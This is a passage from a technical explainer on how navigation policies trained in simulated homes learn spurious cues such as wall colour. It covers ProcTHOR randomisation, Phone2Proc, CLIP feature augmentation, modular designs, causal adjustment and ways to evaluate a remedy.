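Randomising only some of the episodes leaves part of the cue in place. If a share $q$ of episodes has random colours and the rest keep the planted ones, the probability that a red room is a kitchen becomes $(1-q) + q/3$. At $q = 0.8$ this is still 47%, so red still helps the robot find the kitchen when it can't yet see any furniture.

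Repainting the simulated houses at the start of every episode solves two problems that arise when colours stay fixed. Suppose the simulator picks random colours once for each of 20 houses. On average about seven kitchens will be red, but there is a one in five chance of nine or more, which leaves a weak link between red and kitchens. A policy might also learn to recognise a house by its colours, such as a blue hallway wall next to a green one, and memorise where its fridge is.

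ProcTHOR does not repaint walls between training episodes by default. According to Deitke and colleagues, it chooses wall materials when it generates a house, and in 35% of houses every room gets the same one. At the start of each training episode, there is an 80% chance that it randomises object materials, but it does not change walls, floors or ceilings. It also swaps materials only between similar objects, so an apple never gets an orange's material. Fixed walls are a minor concern with 10,000 houses, but a developer who trains in 20 has to add repainting and may also have to widen the palette, because ProcTHOR uses popular paint colours and excludes others, such as bright green.

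Lighting varies more, but it still depends partly on the room. ProcTHOR hangs a light near the middle of every ceiling and takes its daylight from 22 panoramic photographs of Seattle and San Francisco, 16 of them taken at midday. Desk and floor lamps add more light, and because the placement rules decide which rooms get them, lamplight could still indicate the type of room. ProcTHOR weakens this link by switching lamps on and off at random.

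ProcTHOR generates a house's layout by cutting corners off a rectangle, dividing what remains into rooms and picking the door positions at random. The contents of the rooms follow much stricter rules. ProcTHOR chooses what to put on a table or counter using frequencies counted in the hand-made rooms of AI2-THOR and RoboTHOR, so the designers' habits recur in every generated house. Randomising colour and light does not affect these placement cues.

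Moving the furniture at random would weaken cues from object placement, but it can block the robot's way. *SceneBloom* (2026), a house generator, includes a comparison set in which a program reshuffled the floor objects within each room. The walkable floor was fragmented in 37.9% of those houses, compared with 16% to 20% for three other generators. ProcTHOR guards against this by leaving space around large objects and rejecting any house in which the robot can't reach at least five positions in every room.

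Reshuffling objects within rooms leaves the fridge in the kitchen. Moving it to a random room would also break the link between fridge and kitchen, but the policy would not learn to try the kitchen first in an ordinary home. The developer should therefore randomise only the links that the robot is not meant to use.

### Separating appearance from the number of houses

Training usually combines randomised appearance with additional houses, so it is hard to tell which of them helps. Deitke and colleagues trained policies in 10 to 10,000 ProcTHOR houses with material randomisation switched off, stopping each policy once it succeeded in 80% of training episodes. They tested the policies, without further training, in five artist-made houses (the ArchitecTHOR test set), in RoboTHOR and AI2-THOR, and in HM3D, a collection of scanned homes. The last row of the table shows their main policy, which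 was trained with material randomisation.

| Training houses | ArchitecTHOR | RoboTHOR | AI2-THOR | HM3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.3% | 8.5% | 28.7% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 18.6% | 20.9% | 42.0% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 | 17.2% | 33.1% | 53.0% | 4.7% |
| 10,000 | 27.0% | 44.5% | 64.9% | 9.7% |
| 10,000, main policy | 31.4% | 55.0% | 75.7% | 9.0% |

More houses clearly helped in the three sets of composed homes, but each additional house also brought new wall materials, floors and lighting, so the gain does not come from layout alone. Material randomisation appears to add about 4 to 11 points in composed homes (last two rows), although the main policy also trained for a fixed 423 million steps instead of stopping at 80% success, and the longer training could account for some or all of the difference.

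The HM3D column shows the limits of training on varied houses from one generator. Every policy succeeded in fewer than 11% of HM3D episodes, but the main policy reached 53% after further training in 80 HM3D homes. HM3D scans differ from ProcTHOR houses in size and image quality as well as decor, so the low scores are not evidence of a particular shortcut.

*Building Generalizable Agents with a Realistic and Rich 3D Environment* (2018) distinguished early on between randomising colours to help robots cope with new ones and adding scenes to keep them from memorising particular homes. Its robots had to reach a named type of room, a task in which wall colour could be very useful. The study concluded that robots need both kinds of variety.

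*NavOL* (2026) is a policy that learns by imitation while it drives. Its success rate and SPL rose with the number of training scenes. In a separate comparison, randomising the camera also improved its results in new scenes. This suggests that a policy can depend on its exact camera as well as on the decor, but it doesn't show whether wall colour matters.

A developer could isolate the effect of paint by training four policies for the same number of steps, one for each combination of house count (20 or 2,000) and wall colour (planted or changed every episode). If random paint removes the preference for red rooms even in 20 houses, the developer does not need more houses to remove that shortcut. Hoftijzer and colleagues accept that ordinary domain randomisation may well handle wall colour, but they did not include it in their comparison.

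Some recent work trains policies on corrupted images instead of altered homes. In *NavTrust*, retraining ETPNav on corrupted images recovered most of its success in low light. Such training helps with unfamiliar images, but it breaks a correlation only if the corruption makes the cue unreliable, which darkening every room equally does not do.

### Random variants of one real home

Randomisation can also prepare a robot for one particular home. *Phone2Proc* (Deitke, Hendrix and colleagues, 2022) starts with a phone scan that records the home's walls, doors and windows, and the positions of large furniture. From this scan, ProcTHOR builds 1,000 variants of the home in about an hour. It keeps the walls and the positions of large furniture, but changes the furniture models, materials, lighting and small objects, and adds extra clutter to the floor. A policy with EmbCLIP's design, already trained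 in ordinary ProcTHOR houses, is then trained further in these variants.

The team tested such policies on a real robot in two apartments, a RoboTHOR test apartment, a conference room and a cafeteria. Over 75 runs, they succeeded 70.7% of the time, compared with 34.7% for a policy further trained in ordinary ProcTHOR houses. The study's regression gives odds of success only 1.39 times the baseline's, but the raw rates imply about 4.5 times. The smaller figure comes from a coefficient of 0.33, which looks more like a difference of 33 percentage points than a change in log odds.

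This gain does not show how much randomisation helped, because the variants also taught the policies where the walls and large furniture were. To come closer to measuring that, the team trained another policy for the RoboTHOR apartment in a single exact replica, which had taken five days to build. In the unchanged apartment, this policy and the one trained on the variants each succeeded in 11 of 15 runs.

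The team then altered a real home, for example by moving a target 1.5 m, adding clutter or shifting furniture. The replica policy failed after these changes, while the policy trained on variants succeeded. In one run, with the dining furniture moved closer to the wall, the replica policy was searching for the television but stopped when a lamp came into view. Deitke, Hendrix and colleagues think the policy had memorised that the lamp stood next to the television in the replica. The phone scan does not record lamps, so nothing kept a lamp beside the television in the variants.

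Both policies had learned the layout, so the random variation probably explains the difference. But most of the changes had only one run per policy. The variants also changed materials, lights and objects together, so the experiment does not show which of these mattered.

The method also requires a separate scan and separate training for each home, which general randomisation does not. The robots seemed to find their way by recognising large furniture, so an owner who moves the sofa to another room may have to repeat the process.

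### Editing scanned homes

Developers who train a policy on scanned homes can edit the training images to vary how the homes look. *EnvEdit* (2022) does this for vision-and-language navigation. One method changes a home's artistic style while largely preserving what the objects are. Others generate new images in which objects look different or, in one version, disappear. Training on the edited homes improved every score on two sets of routes, and combining policies trained on different kinds of edit improved results further.

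This is good evidence that varied appearance helps in new buildings, but weaker evidence that it reduces reliance on shortcuts. Edits can also contradict the instructions. If the instruction is "turn left at the red sofa" and the edit turns the sofa blue, the policy learns to ignore a colour it should use.

### Changing the features with words

Hoftijzer and colleagues change the numbers that CLIP's image encoder outputs, rather than editing the images. Their method, language-based augmentation, relies on CLIP producing similar numbers for an image and a sentence that describes it.

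Let $T_{\text{red}}$ be the text encoder's output for "a photo of a red wall" and $T_{\text{green}}$ its output for the same sentence with "green". Subtracting one from the other should largely cancel what the sentences share, the photo and the wall, and leave the direction from green to red. Adding this difference to the features $I$ of a green living room should then give roughly the features of a red one, without anyone having to render it. In general,

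$$I' = I + \alpha\,(T_i - T_j), \qquad i \neq j$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. Three colours give 3 × 2 = 6 differences, because the order matters. Hoftijzer and colleagues pick one of the six at random at every time step, use $\alpha = 50$, and standardise the features before they enter the recurrent network. They chose 50 by tuning it to this dataset and this bias, so another cue would need its own value.

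The method does not check the wall's colour. For a green living room, only two of the six differences, red minus green and blue minus green, correspond to a repaint. The other four subtract a colour the room doesn't have. These still work because they make the colour information in the features unreliable.

The augmentation also moves the features in only two of their 1,024 dimensions before standardisation, because two of the six colour differences determine the rest. Red minus blue, for example, is the sum of red minus green and green minus blue. Whatever CLIP encodes about furniture in the other dimensions therefore remains.

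One weakness is that a policy with memory could in principle recover the colour by averaging over many steps, because the six differences average to zero and the method draws a new one at every step. If the disturbance were five times as large as the colour signal, averaging 25 independent steps would reduce it to the size of the signal. Keeping one difference for a whole episode would prevent this and would also be more like a real repaint.

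### What language-based augmentation achieved

The augmentation needs CLIP's final summary of the image, so Hoftijzer and colleagues added it to the open-world version of EmbCLIP. They trained the policy in the painted houses with and without the augmentation, then repainted the target's room.

| Open-world EmbCLIP | Training colours | Target's room repainted | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without augmentation | 45% (SPL 0.22) | 14% (SPL 0.04) | 31 points |
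| With augmentation | 39% (SPL 0.17) | 30% (SPL 0.12) | 9 points |

The augmented policy succeeded about twice as often in repainted rooms, a gain of 16 points, and its training took 90 GPU-hours instead of 88. But it lost 6 points in rooms with familiar colours, so its average success rate is higher only if the target's room has an unfamiliar colour in more than 6/(6 + 16), or about 27%, of homes. A developer who cares most about the worst case would still choose it when unfamiliar colours are rarer than that.

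The augmentation reduced reliance on colour, but it looks less useful in practice when compared with the closed-world version of EmbCLIP. Without any remedy, that version also succeeded in 30% of episodes when the target's room changed colour, and it succeeded in 68% with the training colours. For a robot that only has to find objects from a fixed list, the untreated closed-world policy was therefore as good as the augmented one after the colour change and much better with the training colours.

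The room-type classifier also improved when Hoftijzer and colleagues trained it on augmented features and tested it on ordinary ones. Its accuracy on images with objects rose from 17% to 50%. Averaged over the six combinations of room and colour, the share of images it labelled according to their wall colour fell from about 82% to 44%. It correctly named 87% of red living rooms, but some combinations hardly benefited. For example, it still called 77% of green kitchens bedrooms.

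For images of bare walls, floors and ceilings, the team wanted the classifier to choose each room type equally often. Their measure of the distance from that ideal fell from 0.44 to 0.37, which they count as an improvement. But the measure can't distinguish a classifier that follows colour from one that ignores it, since one that calls every bare room a kitchen scores 0.44, the same as one that always follows the paint. The individual results are more useful, and they show that the classifier had stopped following blue, because it now called almost all blue rooms kitchens, but still called about 70% of green rooms bedrooms.

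The main limitation is that the developer has to know the cue and be able to describe it, which rules out cues such as textures too fine for people to notice. The descriptions also named the same three colours used in the test, so the results do not show how the policy would perform with other wall colours, such as yellow. Hoftijzer and colleagues hope to extend the method to links between objects, such as pillows and beds. It is still unclear whether changing "a pillow on a bed" to "a pillow on a sofa" shifts CLIP's features as cleanly as a change of colour does.

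### Changing what the policy receives

A developer who can redesign the policy can remove a spurious cue from its input. A depth image shows the shape of a room but not its paint, so a policy that receives only depth cannot rely on wall colour. A policy that receives both depth and colour images may perform more consistently in dim light, as some VLN systems did, but it can still rely on wall colour.

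Giving up colour makes many targets harder to recognise, and relying on depth introduces other failures. VLFM performed well on dark images but never succeeded when its depth measurements were noisy. Deitke, Hendrix and colleagues chose not to use depth because few depth cameras are available, their field of view is often narrow and their measurements are fairly noisy.

A modular design keeps the colour image but restricts which components use it. An object detector turns each image into labels such as "fridge", a map stores where the labelled objects are, and a planner chooses the route from the map alone. Repainting a wall can therefore change the route only if it changes the detector's labels or how the system builds its map.

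Having a separate detector makes the design easier to test than a single network. The developer can collect images from the same positions before and after a repaint and compare the detector's output, without running any episodes. If the detector reports fridges more readily in front of red walls, it relies on wall colour, and retraining that one part may be enough.

A learned planner can still rely on shortcuts that do not involve colour. When searching for a kettle, for example, it may stop beside plates because kettles were always near plates in training. The labels can also bring colour back as a cue if they include it, as the text descriptions in SOL-Nav do.

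Detector errors are the main new risk, because the planner can't look at the image again. Suppose the detector wrongly reports a fridge in one image out of 200. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false report in a search of 200 images is

$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{200} \approx 0.63$$

so a robot that stops at the first report would often stop in the wrong place. Requiring two reports in a row would cut the chance to about 0.5%. In practice it helps less, because a cupboard that looks like a fridge in one image will probably look like one in the next. It also makes the robot more likely to miss a small target that it sees only briefly.

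In Gervet's real-home experiment, the modular system did far better than the end-to-end one, which makes the modular design attractive whatever the cause. But the experiment did not vary any cues, so it does not show that the modular system avoided shortcuts.

### Causal adjustment

Another option is to leave the homes and sensors as they are and change how the policy learns from them. Causal adjustment, a technique from statistics that researchers have also applied to VLN, treats the cue as a confounder, a factor linked to both the image and the action. The most common version is

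$$P(a \mid \mathrm{do}(x)) = \sum_z P(a \mid x, z)\,P(z)$$

where $a$ is the action, $x$ is the relevant part of the view and $z$ is the confounder, such as wall colour. The policy considers the same furniture with red, green and blue walls, and weights each case by how common that colour is overall rather than how common it is with that furniture. If 80% of kitchens are red but only a third of all rooms are, red therefore counts for a third.

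The formula needs examples of every combination of $x$ and $z$. The painted houses had no green kitchens, so the training data provide no basis for estimating $P(a \mid x, z)$ for a green kitchen, and the network's estimate is a guess. Adjustment is therefore more promising for the imperfect correlations in real homes than for a perfect correlation planted in the training data. The developer must also identify the confounders or find a substitute for them.

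### How to judge a remedy

The developer should first repeat the deceptive test that exposed the problem, using the same layouts and starting points for the policy before and after the remedy, and record which room the robot enters first, where it stops and the success rate. A treated policy that no longer favours the red room has lost the shortcut, even if unfamiliar colours still lower its success rate by a few points. The test should exclude any homes used to tune the remedy, for example to choose $\alpha$. Several training runs with different random seeds are also necessary, because a single run may have avoided the shortcut by luck.

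The treated policy also has to be tested in unchanged homes, because a worse policy can have a smaller fall in success rate. A policy that succeeds in 10% of episodes both before and after a repaint, for example, has no fall at all. Language-based augmentation reduced the relative fall from 69% to 23%, but it also lowered success in familiar rooms by 6 points, which the relative fall does not show. The developer should publish all four success rates, as in the table above.

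Finally, the developer should test a cue that the remedy was not designed for, because a policy that can no longer use one cue may turn to another. The floor is a suitable cue in the painted houses, because all the kitchens had one floor, all the bedrooms had another, and the sentences about walls don't mention floors. The developer can leave the walls in their training colours, swap the floors of the kitchen and the bedroom, and send the treated and untreated policies to find the fridge. If the treated policy enters the bedroom first more often than the untreated one, the remedy has shifted its reliance from the walls to the floor.
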